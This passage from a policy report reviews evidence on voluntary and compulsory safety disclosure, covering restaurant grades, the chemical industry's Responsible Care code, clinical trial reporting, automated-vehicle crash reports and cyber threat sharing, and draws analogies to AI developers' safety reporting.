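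Maricopa County in Arizona came closer to the conditions that the theory assumes. From October 2011, inspectors there asked each restaurant before an inspection whether it wanted its letter grade posted on the county website. Posting was free and the county vouched for the grade. If a restaurant declined, the site showed "not participating". *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade.

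Many of the Maricopa restaurants that declined to take part had nothing bad to hide, since 49% of them would have earned an A. Among A restaurants, the cleaner ones were less likely to take part. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants stayed out to show that they didn't need a certificate. Customers who assumed that a restaurant had a dirty kitchen because it didn't take part would have been wrong about half the time, which makes it somewhat easier for restaurants with dirty kitchens to avoid suspicion. Restaurants had to choose before the inspection, so some may also have declined in case the inspector came on a bad day.

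How officials present a finding also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when San Francisco's hygiene scores appeared on the review site Yelp, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants, and by a further 9% when Yelp added a prominent warning.

### Telling rivals and regulators

All of this concerns qualities that customers will pay for. A dirty kitchen makes a restaurant's own customers ill, but a company that buys an AI model to answer customer emails has little reason to pay extra for one that won't help a stranger build a weapon. If most of the danger falls on people who aren't buying, customers won't reward a developer for disclosing its safety findings, and the unravelling won't start.

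Firms also have little incentive to share safety findings with rivals. Suppose one of six AI developers finds a flaw in a training method they all use. Warning the others would cost it 10 in legal review and lost secrecy, and would save the other five 4 each. The warning is worth 20 to the industry, twice its cost, but the developer that found the flaw gets none of that benefit. In a close race, the warning would also help its competitors catch up. Polinsky and Shavell avoid this problem by assuming that each firm sells a different product, so one firm's findings reveal nothing about another firm's product. That assumption fits AI developers badly, because their models have much in common.

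Sharing safety findings can expose trade secrets. A useful account of a failure may have to explain how the developer trained the model, and outside testers who work with an unreleased model may learn what it can do months before rivals would. Competitors who exchange findings directly may also face antitrust problems, particularly if they reveal release dates or agree to hold products back.

The threat of being sued for hiding a danger gives a firm a reason to disclose it, but a test report can also become evidence that the firm knew about the danger and sold the product anyway. Jin and colleagues cite research suggesting that a drug company may stay silent about possible health risks for fear of litigation, and that this can lead it to withhold good news too. A firm might also worry that if it shares results once, people will demand an explanation when it stops. Bederson and colleagues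 found no evidence of this motive among Maricopa's restaurants, which have less to explain than drug companies do.

Unlike a customer, a regulator can order a recall or delay a launch, so a firm that reports its own mistake risks being punished for it. Some aviation programmes address this by protecting the people who report.

Some AI findings are dangerous to publish. A full account of how a model broke into a computer network would help criminals. The developer can instead share such findings confidentially with a government agency, but then customers don't see them and can't reward the developer for its openness. Developers therefore need another reason to share confidentially, such as goodwill, a wish for the agency's help or a legal duty.

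### Can a duty to disclose discourage testing?

A legal duty to disclose test results can discourage testing, because a firm that never tests has no bad results to disclose. The example in which half the firms had tested shows how strong this effect can be. When disclosure was voluntary, a silent firm earned 41 whatever it knew. A firm that tested had a 59% chance of scoring above 41, in which case it gained an average of 29 by publishing. The test was therefore worth 0.59 × 29, or about 17, and every firm that could test for less than 17 did so.

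Now suppose the law makes firms publish any result they have, and firms obey. Customers know that a silent firm has not tested, so they pay it 50. They pay a firm that tests whatever it scores, which also averages 50. The firm gains nothing on average from testing, so it won't pay even 1 for a test. Firms therefore stop testing, and the good results they used to publish disappear without any bad ones being revealed.

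The example is extreme. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a test keeps some value under mandatory disclosure because firms can adjust their prices once they know how risky the product is. But Polinsky and Shavell prove that the test is always worth less to the firm than under voluntary disclosure, because the firm can't hide a bad result and customers no longer suspect firms that don't test of hiding one.

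They conclude that either regime can be better for society, and they could not find a simple rule for telling which. A mandate means that customers learn whatever bad results firms have. Firms run more tests when disclosure is voluntary, but the additional results that reach the public are all favourable, which helps little if the main worry is an undisclosed danger. The model leaves out a better reason to want more tests, because it assumes that firms choose how carefully to make a product before they learn how harmful it is. In practice, a firm that finds a fault may fix it without telling anyone, and a rule that discouraged the test would leave the fault in place.

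Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. This removes the conflict in their basic model. Customers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk, so the two disclosure rules have the same effect, and firms still have a reason to test because they want to know how much they will owe. This result depends on the firm being able to pay. An AI developer whose product caused a large enough disaster would go bankrupt before it had paid for all the harm, and knowing this weakens its reason to test.

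A government could make testing compulsory as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly regulate how much firms find out, it should also make them disclose it. American drug law comes close to requiring both, since a company can't get a drug approved without testing it.

But regulators have to know what to ask for. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers have to test their products against a flame for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test whether the smoke is poisonous. A fixed list of AI tests would have similar gaps, and the gaps would grow as developers released models with abilities the drafters hadn't thought to test.

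## What happened when industries adopted safety codes without penalties?

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, is among the most closely studied voluntary safety schemes. It began in Canada, where Dow surveyed people living around its plants in the early 1980s. Those within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, but those further away judged it by the whole industry's reputation, so running clean plants did little for Dow's image. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, trace the code to a one-page statement of good intentions that Canada's chemical producers wrote in 1979. Signing was optional, and several companies held back, partly because their lawyers feared a judge would use the statement against them after an accident. In 1984, the year of the Bhopal disaster, the Canadian association made the statement a condition of membership.

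The American association followed at the end of the decade. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. King and Lenox describe a programme of ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. All of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt it. The codes covered emergencies, pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution and the handling of products after sale. They required certain procedures but set no targets for emissions or accidents. Each company chose its own targets and pace.

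Every year each member assessed itself, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. At first, according to Nash, members had no deadline for putting the practices in place, and only a consultant saw each member's progress. In 1996 the board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and gave one of its committees the names of the firms that were behind, so that board members and staff could press them to do more. The association could expel persistent offenders, but it had not done so by the time of King and Lenox's study. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Still, a few firms reportedly resigned because of the pressure.

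American chemical distributors launched a similar code in 1991 and did enforce it. In 1995 their association ended the memberships of three companies that refused an outside review of their policies, and it ended nine more after voting in 1998 to require on-site audits. The distributors had a commercial reason to be strict. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check on their distributors, so a distributor with many suppliers faced a different inspection from each. A single audit that every supplier accepted would spare it those repeated inspections.

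### Pollution at members' plants

King and Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. Their data from the Toxics Release Inventory covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but the members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by the size of spill that a company must report to the government, so that mild and deadly substances would not count equally. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business normally emitted in each year, and scored every plant by how far it was above or below that estimate.

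Firms with poor scores were more likely to be members. So were large firms, firms that made little besides chemicals, and firms whose names business students recognised in a survey. (King and Lenox admit that members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.)

Members improved more slowly than non-members in an analysis that adjusted for measured differences between firms, such as size and starting emissions. The gap was no longer statistically significant in a second analysis that used fixed effects, which compare each firm or plant with itself over time so that permanent differences, such as an awkward site, can't distort the result.

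But the second method's estimate rested on the few firms that joined Responsible Care late or left early, because companies that belonged throughout the period never changed their status. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme slowed its members' improvement, though they are more confident that it didn't speed it up. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that members had improved "significantly slower" than the industry as a whole, but only the first method supports that claim.

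The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly 50% over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members kept improving at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped by directing public attention to the companies outside it, a benefit that their comparison of members with non-members would not detect.

Canadian members of Responsible Care cut their emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. Moffet and colleagues do not attribute the whole drop to the code, because government reporting rules, legal phase-outs and a separate voluntary programme also reduced emissions. The officials and environmental advocates they interviewed did think the code had spread the cuts to every member instead of just a few leaders. Their opinion is informed, but nobody compared these members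 with similar companies outside the code.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger try to deal with selection more elaborately. They point out that King and Lenox's first result could reflect the kind of firm that joined. They also distrust the production figures that King and Lenox used to estimate plant size in earlier years, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report this to the government as 0.8, 8 or 80.

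They looked for influences on a firm's decision to join that had no direct effect on the plant they were measuring. Suppose Dow is under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the promised work anyway. Dow's plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. If emissions in Louisiana then fall by more than at similar plants, the programme is a plausible cause. The method assumes that Dow doesn't copy the New Jersey improvements in Louisiana, which would reduce emissions there whether or not the firm had joined.

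Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's final analysis, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. Pollution across the whole sample fell by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of that decline. Pollution per employee was 15.1% higher. An earlier version with 2,735 plants had found no significant difference, with a plausible range from 2% less pollution per employee to 12% more. The size of any harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version is consistent with a large reduction in pollution.

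The earlier version also found that plants that had been cleaner tended to do worse under Responsible Care, while some of the dirtier ones reduced their pollution, perhaps because other members pressed them or showed them how. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could detect a significant reduction at only about 1% of participating plants.

### Accidents

Responsible Care seems to have done more for safety than for pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran examined 304 accidents at American chemical plants between 1988 and 2001, each of which killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

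Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. To allow for selection and for differences in size and hazard, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated how many accidents members would have had without the programme. Their estimate was 4.31 per 100 plants, compared with a predicted 1.32 under the programme, a reduction of 69%.

They offer a sensible explanation for why the same code might reduce accidents but not pollution. An accident costs a company money in damages and insurance, and managers can prevent some accidents by paying more attention. Responsible Care made chief executives sign reports on safety and answer to one another at regional meetings. But cutting toxic releases often requires expensive equipment, and the law didn't restrict several of the chemicals involved, so a company might gain little by cutting them.

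The 69% figure is much less reliable than it looks. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, and the estimated effect on fatal accidents was not significant. The method also produced an impossible result. It predicted that, without the programme, there would be 6.70 accidents per 100 plants involving leaks, fires, explosions or breaches of rules related to the code, but only 4.31 accidents of all kinds, which include these.

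When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with similar plants elsewhere, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The code may well have prevented accidents, but probably far fewer than the headline figure.

### What outside auditors changed

By 2002 the American association had decided that Responsible Care needed an overhaul. Phillips, who managed the programme, explains that 87% of it went beyond legal requirements in 1988 but only 25% did by 2002, because the law had come to require more of what it covered. Performance had levelled off in some areas, and few outsiders recognised or supported the programme.

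Since the mid-1990s, members had been able to invite a team of industry managers and outsiders to check that they had the required procedures, but each company owned the report on its plant and decided who saw it. The association now proposed compulsory audits by independent firms. Members argued fiercely over this, partly because the industry was in a downturn and partly because some doubted that such audits improved performance. Despite the objections, the association launched the certification system in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their audits.

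Researchers used the change to test what independent checks add to a voluntary code. They measured how members' results changed after 2005 and subtracted the change at other chemical plants over the same years.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

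If independent checks change little, members may already have been doing their best, as the norms theory would predict. Another possible explanation is that these auditors, like those in the Canadian scheme, did not check emissions. In a draft of the pollution study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain that a certificate shows that a company has a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. A member could have a well-documented system and still run a plant that polluted heavily. Similarly, an auditor who confirmed only that an AI developer had a procedure for testing its models would not establish whether the models were safe.

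The law also made any effect of certification harder to find. It required even non-members to follow about three quarters of the code's original practices, so certification could change less.

Audits of management systems may still work elsewhere. The draft describes two studies of ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard on which the association modelled its certification. Both found that certified plants reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones, but King and colleagues had found in 2005 that ISO certification was not correlated with reductions in emissions.

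### Government programmes with voluntary pledges

Researchers still disagree about whether the EPA's 33/50 programme was effective. Its headline reduction included cuts made before the programme began and others that an ozone treaty required. Khanna and Damon (1999) and Innes and Sam (2008) concluded that the programme was effective. Vidovic and Khanna found that releases had fallen but that taking part in the programme was not associated with the fall.

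In the second half of the 1990s, the US Department of Energy ran a programme with electricity companies called Climate Challenge. Each company signed an agreement to limit its greenhouse gas emissions, with no penalty for failure. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, found that companies that joined at the start cooperated in substance, while those that joined later tended to cooperate only symbolically.

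Delmas and Montes-Sancho attribute the difference to stronger political pressure on the companies that joined first. Once those companies had given the programme a good reputation, later members could benefit from it with little effort. A company can therefore free-ride on a scheme after joining it, as well as from outside, and a rising number of members may mean that the average member is doing less. But the early joiners were different companies under different pressures, so the programme may not have caused their better performance.

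### Salt in British food

The British government loosened a voluntary scheme of salt targets that was already running. In the 2000s the Food Standards Agency, a government body with some independence from ministers, set salt targets for about 80 categories of food. Manufacturers had no legal duty to meet them, but the agency monitored their progress and publicised the issue. Surveys measured the population's salt intake from urine samples.

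In 2011 the government moved this work into the Public Health Responsibility Deal, a partnership with industry under the Department of Health. Companies chose which pledges to sign and reported on their own progress. The first salt pledge kept the agency's existing targets for 2012, so the move initially changed who monitored the companies more than it changed the targets.

Laverty and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake, cardiovascular disease and gastric cancer incidence in England*, compared the trend in salt intake before and after the change:

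| Average yearly fall in daily salt intake | 2003 to 2010 | After the 2011 change |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.20 g | 0.11 g |
| Women | 0.12 g | 0.07 g |

Salt intake kept falling after 2011, but only a little over half as fast as before. Laverty and colleagues used a computer simulation of the population's health to estimate that the slowdown had led to about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer.

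These estimates assume that salt intake would otherwise have kept falling at the earlier rate. It might not have, because manufacturers probably made the easiest cuts first, and customers may notice further cuts in a product that has already lost much of its salt. The new arrangements covered all of England at once, which left no comparison group. The urine surveys were also years apart, so they can't show exactly when the trend changed. The slowdown is fairly well established, but the Responsibility Deal may have caused only part of it, in which case the disease estimates are too high.

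### Which explanations fit

Responsible Care's pollution record mostly supports the incentive theory. Dirtier firms joined, as adverse selection predicts, and members then improved no faster than other companies. Moral hazard would explain why some did worse, but the evidence for that is less consistent. The improvement at some of the dirtiest plants is weak evidence for peer pressure and shared learning.

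The accident results are the best evidence that Responsible Care did any good, but they don't show that a code can make firms act against their own interests. Preventing an explosion saves a company money, and the code may only have made managers notice this. An AI developer has a similar reason to stop its model from deleting customers' files, but a weaker reason to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers.

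Climate Challenge is the clearest case of free riding by members. Selection explains at least part of the apparent success of 33/50, and whether the programme itself helped remains in dispute. The evidence of a benefit is stronger for Britain's early salt targets, since intake fell steadily while a public agency set the targets and checked progress. The slowdown after 2011 is consistent with moral hazard, because companies had less reason to keep cutting salt once they were reporting on themselves.

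King and Lenox concluded that a voluntary code probably needs informed outsiders who can inspect members and impose penalties. They contrasted Responsible Care with the self-regulation of American nuclear operators, which a government regulator backed. According to the certification studies, inspectors also have to measure the harm itself, because a company can pass an audit of its procedures without becoming any safer.

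## What changed when reporting of safety information became compulsory?

A law that makes organisations report safety information can lead to more reports, better reports or safer conduct, and evidence of one isn't evidence of the others. Suppose the companies in an industry have 100 accidents a year and report 20 of them. A new law raises the share they report to 80%, and the companies, whose records outsiders can now see, cut their accidents to 50. Reports double to 40 a year even though accidents have halved, so anyone who counted only the reports would think the industry had become twice as dangerous.

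US authorities have tried to replace voluntary reporting with a legal duty to report on clinical trials, automated vehicles and cyber attacks. The clinical trials law is the oldest of the three and has the best compliance data.

### Clinical trials before the law

The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of medical trials, in 2000, and for several years registration was largely voluntary. A register can't force anyone to publish results, but it lets doctors see which registered trials have no published results.

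From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish a new trial unless the researchers had registered it before enrolling patients. Because researchers need publications, the journals had more power over them than most trade associations have over their members. But the condition did not require researchers to report results, so a company could still leave an unfavourable trial unpublished.

*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) covers trials behind psychiatric and neurological drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Among 101 trials that predated compulsory reporting, sponsors registered 64% and posted results on the register for 10%. Researchers published all 72 trials with positive results, none misleadingly. Of the other 29, they left 10 unpublished and published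 7 with a misleading interpretation.

If those seven papers made their trials look successful, a doctor reading the journals would have seen 79 apparent successes in 91 published trials, or 87%. The true rate was 72 in 101, or 71%. The FDA had these results when it approved the drugs, but doctors, patients and other researchers did not.

### The duty to report trial results

In 2007, Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act, which requires sponsors of certain trials to register them on ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Sponsors must also post a summary of the results within a year of the "primary completion date", when researchers take the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. The register held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but most fall outside the Act, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and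 results*. The Act doesn't cover observational studies, for example, or the small phase 1 trials that first test a drug in people.

For ten years it was also unclear which trials the Act covered. A 2012 study found that sponsors had reported 22% of trials, whether on time or late, and a 2015 study found 13% on time and 38% overall, but both probably included some trials that had no duty to report. The government settled the question with a detailed rule that took effect in January 2017. The rule also let the FDA fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day a report was late.

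DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked whether sponsors then reported their results. They downloaded the whole register repeatedly from March 2018 to September 2019 and applied the rule's criteria to each record. Of 316,342 trials, they identified 4,209 whose results were due, leaving out trials whose records were too incomplete to tell.

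| Status in September 2019 | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor reported within a year | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Sponsor reported late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Sponsor had not reported | 1,523 | 36.2% |

Sponsors had reported 63.8% of the trials at some point but broken the law in 59% of cases. The share reported on time had not improved since July 2018.

Companies did better than universities and hospitals. After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that a company's odds of reporting on time were about three times those of a sponsor outside industry and government. Tripling the odds would raise a 20% chance of reporting on time to about 43%. Sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few. The US government's own trials had the worst record of any group, with 31.4% reported on time.

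When DeVito and colleagues wrote, they knew of no fines the FDA had imposed and found no public record of any enforcement under the rule. They estimated that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion by September 2019. Although reporting was legally required, the FDA was running the scheme much like a voluntary one in those years. An FDA official had told them in 2018 that the agency's goal was "voluntary compliance with the law", and that it would concentrate on higher-risk trials and repeat offenders.

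### What an unenforced duty achieved

The law had some effect even without fines. Sponsors submitted many more results as the one-year deadline approached, and the surge was larger among companies. Sponsors who were ignoring the law would have had little reason to time their reports to its deadline. Once a trial was overdue, though, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. Companies seem to have either met the deadline or given up on reporting, perhaps because nobody was pressing them about overdue trials.

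The low compliance is surprising given the size of the fines. Suppose it costs a sponsor $40,000 to prepare its results, and that a report a year late would incur 365 × $10,000 = $3.65 million if the FDA imposed the fine. Reporting on time is cheaper as long as the chance of being fined is above 40,000/3,650,000, or about 1.1%. Either sponsors thought the chance was lower than that, or many weren't making the calculation. The poor record of small sponsors suggests that the second explanation matters too, because a hospital running its only trial may have no staff who know the rule. A reminder might be enough for the hospital, but a company that has decided not to report probably needs a credible threat.

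Under the 2007 Act, 41% of all due trials reported results on time, but compliance was much better among trials that led to an approved drug. Zou and colleagues found that sponsors had registered all 41 trials in their sample that came under the Act and had posted results for all of them, 78% within 30 days of the drug's approval. These sponsors had good reason to keep the FDA's goodwill, because they were dealing with the agency on a valuable product when their results fell due.

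The rise from 10% to 100% still overstates the law's effect. ClinicalTrials.gov had no results section until 2008, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* notes, so sponsors of the earlier trials would have had to add theirs retroactively. Professional norms were also changing. The Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known code of medical research ethics, has called for registration since 2008 and for reporting of results since 2013.

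Some evidence suggests that the quality of reporting also improved. Six of the trials covered by the Act had results that weren't positive. Researchers published all six, only one of them misleadingly. Before the Act, 17 of 29 such trials were unpublished or reported misleadingly. With only six trials under the Act, chance could explain the difference (an exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.09). Earlier research cited by DeVito and colleagues provides better evidence. It found that results on the register were often more complete than the journal articles about the same trials. Sponsors all fill in the same tables on the register, which makes it harder to leave out an awkward outcome.

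Europe's experience was similar. The European Union requires sponsors of drug trials to post results within a year, and in 2018 researchers, including DeVito and Goldacre, found that sponsors had done so for 49.5% of due trials. DeVito and colleagues believe compliance will improve only when regulators routinely impose fines. Meanwhile, they run a public website that lists the sponsor of each overdue trial, which is possible only because registration is compulsory.

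### Automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began with a voluntary scheme for automated cars. From 2017 it invited developers to publish safety self-assessments describing how they designed and tested their vehicles. Each company decided what to include. Like the safety frameworks that AI developers publish, these documents described a company's approach to safety rather than recording its crashes.

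In June 2021 NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes of vehicles with Level 2 driver assistance or Level 3 to 5 automated driving, according to Driving Vision News' *NHTSA Mandates Prompt AD, ADAS Crash Reporting* (2021). Level 2 systems can steer and control speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. At Levels 3 to 5 the car drives itself in at least some conditions. Companies must report a crash if the system was in use shortly beforehand and the consequences were serious enough, such as someone dying or going to hospital. NHTSA's acting head, Steven Cliff, said the agency needed the data for its safety work.

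NHTSA used its existing power to demand information, so it did not need a new law, and it addressed the order to a list of named companies (NHTSA, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, 2025). It could therefore act much faster than the government did on clinical trials, where a clear rule arrived ten years after the Act. It could also change the order easily. An amended version took effect in August 2021, within seven weeks of the original, and NHTSA revised it again in 2023 and 2025.

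The revision that took effect on 16 June 2025 loosened the requirements. NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said it would let companies "spend less time on unnecessary process while still advancing safety" (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025).

The order almost certainly increased the amount of crash information that reached the regulator, because the self-assessments had not asked for any. Comparing companies with it is much harder:

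- A manufacturer and an operator may both report the same crash, sometimes with different details. NHTSA warns that some of its charts therefore show totals higher than the number of crashes.
- The reports don't give the total distance a company's fleet has driven. If one company reports 60 crashes over 30 million miles and another reports 10 over 1 million, the first has six times as many crashes but a fifth of the crash rate.
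- Companies differ in how much they find out. A robotaxi operator that monitors its cars remotely will learn of nearly every collision, whereas a carmaker may hear of a crash only if the customer complains or the car transmits data.

Mandatory crash reporting can reward carmakers for collecting less data from their vehicles, because they will then have fewer crashes to report. A duty to disclose test results can discourage testing in the same way.

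The 2025 revision also makes trends hard to interpret. NHTSA publishes the data from before and after June 2025 in separate files because the revision changed what companies have to fill in. If reports fall after that date, the cars may have become safer, or companies may be required to report less. It is even harder to tell whether the 2021 order itself reduced crashes, because there is no equivalent national record from before the order and companies have been putting more of these vehicles on the road.

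### Voluntary sharing of cyber threats

A company that detects a cyber attack can help others by sharing technical traces of it, such as the internet address it came from. Before 2015, companies had no convenient way to share these traces with the federal government, according to *Implementation of CISA 2015*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 kept sharing voluntary for companies. It required the government to build a system for receiving their information and removed some of the legal risks of using it. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists protections that include an exemption from antitrust law, confidential treatment of commercial information, and a guarantee that sharing a document with the government doesn't waive attorney-client privilege. These protections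 correspond closely to the reasons firms give for keeping safety findings to themselves.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency opened the system, called Automated Indicator Sharing, in 2016. (Confusingly, people refer to both the agency and the 2015 Act as CISA.) Taking part was free. In DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security counted participants and the items they shared:

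| Year | Participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, at about the same rate among federal agencies and other organisations. The Record reported in 2024 that the inspector general blamed the decline partly on the agency's failure to recruit and keep participants. The 2015 Act had removed legal obstacles to sharing but gave companies no new reason to share. Participants can also receive warnings without contributing any.

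Two participants account for most of the changes in volume. Nearly all of the drop in 2022 occurred because one federal agency stopped sharing, having previously contributed about 9 million items. The recovery in 2024 came from a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March of that year and added more than 4 million items to each of the system's two main collections. Without it, the 2024 total would have been below 2.3 million. A sharing scheme can therefore seem healthy by volume even though that volume depends on one company continuing to participate.

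Volume is also a poor measure of usefulness. DHS OIG (2022) found that the agency had made limited progress in improving the information's quality, even though participation had grown in 2019 and 2020. For its 2025 report, the inspector general asked 135 participants what they thought of the system, and only 10 replied. All 10 were private organisations, and those the inspector general interviewed found it useful. But this is weak evidence, because organisations that value a service are more likely to answer questions about it.

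### The 2015 law's lapsing protections

Congress set the 2015 Act to expire after ten years and has struggled to renew it. The Act lapsed on 1 October 2025 during a government shutdown. Congress revived it until the end of January 2026, but it then lapsed again for a few days. President Trump signed a retroactive renewal on 3 February, and Congress later extended the Act to 11 December 2026.

The Act's long-term future is still unsettled. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026), but the Senate had not begun to debate its own version by early November. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) explains that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up renewal because he wants it to address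 free speech. Government funding also runs out on 11 December, and CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported in late November that lawmakers had not agreed on how to extend it.

The lapses offer a rough test of how much the protections matter. Thirty-five business associations told Congress that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the Act provides. But according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026), the lapse in October 2025 had little effect on sharing. Both could be right, because the lapse was short and companies may have guessed that Congress would restore their protection. They might react very differently to a permanent expiry. The business associations also have an interest in keeping legal protections for their members.

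### The cyber reporting duty that has not begun

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022, ten months after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel line on the East Coast. The act will require organisations in sectors such as energy, health care and transport to report a substantial incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. The government wants the reports so that it can help victims quickly and warn other likely targets. The cybersecurity agency estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Fewer than a hundred organisations outside the federal government were using the voluntary system in 2024.

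None of those 316,000 organisations has to report under the Act until the agency's final rule takes effect. The agency published a proposal in April 2024 but missed Congress's deadline of October 2025 and its own targets of May and September 2026. Companies had complained about the cost, unclear definitions and having to report the same incident to several agencies. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reports that the agency also had to postpone its public meetings on the rule when its department ran out of funding.

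The agency sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still under review on 11 November, more than four and a half years after the Act became law, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), a legal commentary, predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027. Once it does, the agency will be able to subpoena organisations that fail to report, and the government will be able to take them to court. For now, the agency encourages companies to report voluntarily, and in November it gave them a more detailed form.

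The delay also means that the cyber case can't yet show what compulsory reporting achieves. Comparing the old voluntary system with the new duty will be difficult even after the rule takes effect, because their counts will measure different things. The voluntary system handles millions of technical traces, most of them from a few sources, while the new rule will collect accounts of individual attacks.

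### Which effects have evidence?

| | More reports | Better reports | Safer conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Strong evidence, despite many missing results | Some evidence, partly from a small sample | Not measured in these studies |
| Automated vehicles | Very likely, with no comparable earlier count | Standard questions, but duplicates and gaps | No usable comparison |
| Cybersecurity | None yet from the duty; voluntary participation fell | Limited progress under the voluntary system | Not measured in the official reviews |

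The best evidence that a mandate increases reporting comes from the clinical trials law, which increased it even when regulators weren't collecting fines. The law also gives some reason to think that a standard format improves what sponsors report. None of the three fields offers good evidence that compulsory reporting made anyone behave more safely.

To find such an effect, researchers would need a measure of harm that doesn't come from the reports. Insurance claims might work for cars, since drivers file them regardless of what NHTSA asks for, and hospital records might show whether doctors stopped prescribing a drug after its maker posted poor results. The restaurant studies came closer to measuring conduct because inspectors scored the kitchens directly. Legislators who want to know whether an AI incident-reporting law reduces incidents will need a similar outside measure, ideally one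 that begins before the law takes effect.

Somebody also has to act on the information. A crash report can make roads safer if it leads the regulator to investigate a fault or the manufacturer to fix it, and a cyber report can protect a hospital if the hospital receives a warning before it is attacked. Both depend on officials having the staff and powers to use the reports, which a reporting duty doesn't provide by itself.

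## Which voluntary schemes have lasted, and what kept them going?

The American nuclear industry provides the best example of a voluntary safety scheme that has not weakened. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the utilities that ran the country's reactors had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and press them to improve. No law requires a utility to join, but according to INPO, every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member continuously.

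Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) notes that a panel President Carter appointed after the accident recommended such a body. The utilities also had their own reasons for wanting one. In a transcript from the NRC (the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator), one of INPO's founders recalls that the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation". The utilities wanted inspectors who would ask how well a plant ran, even if it broke no rules.

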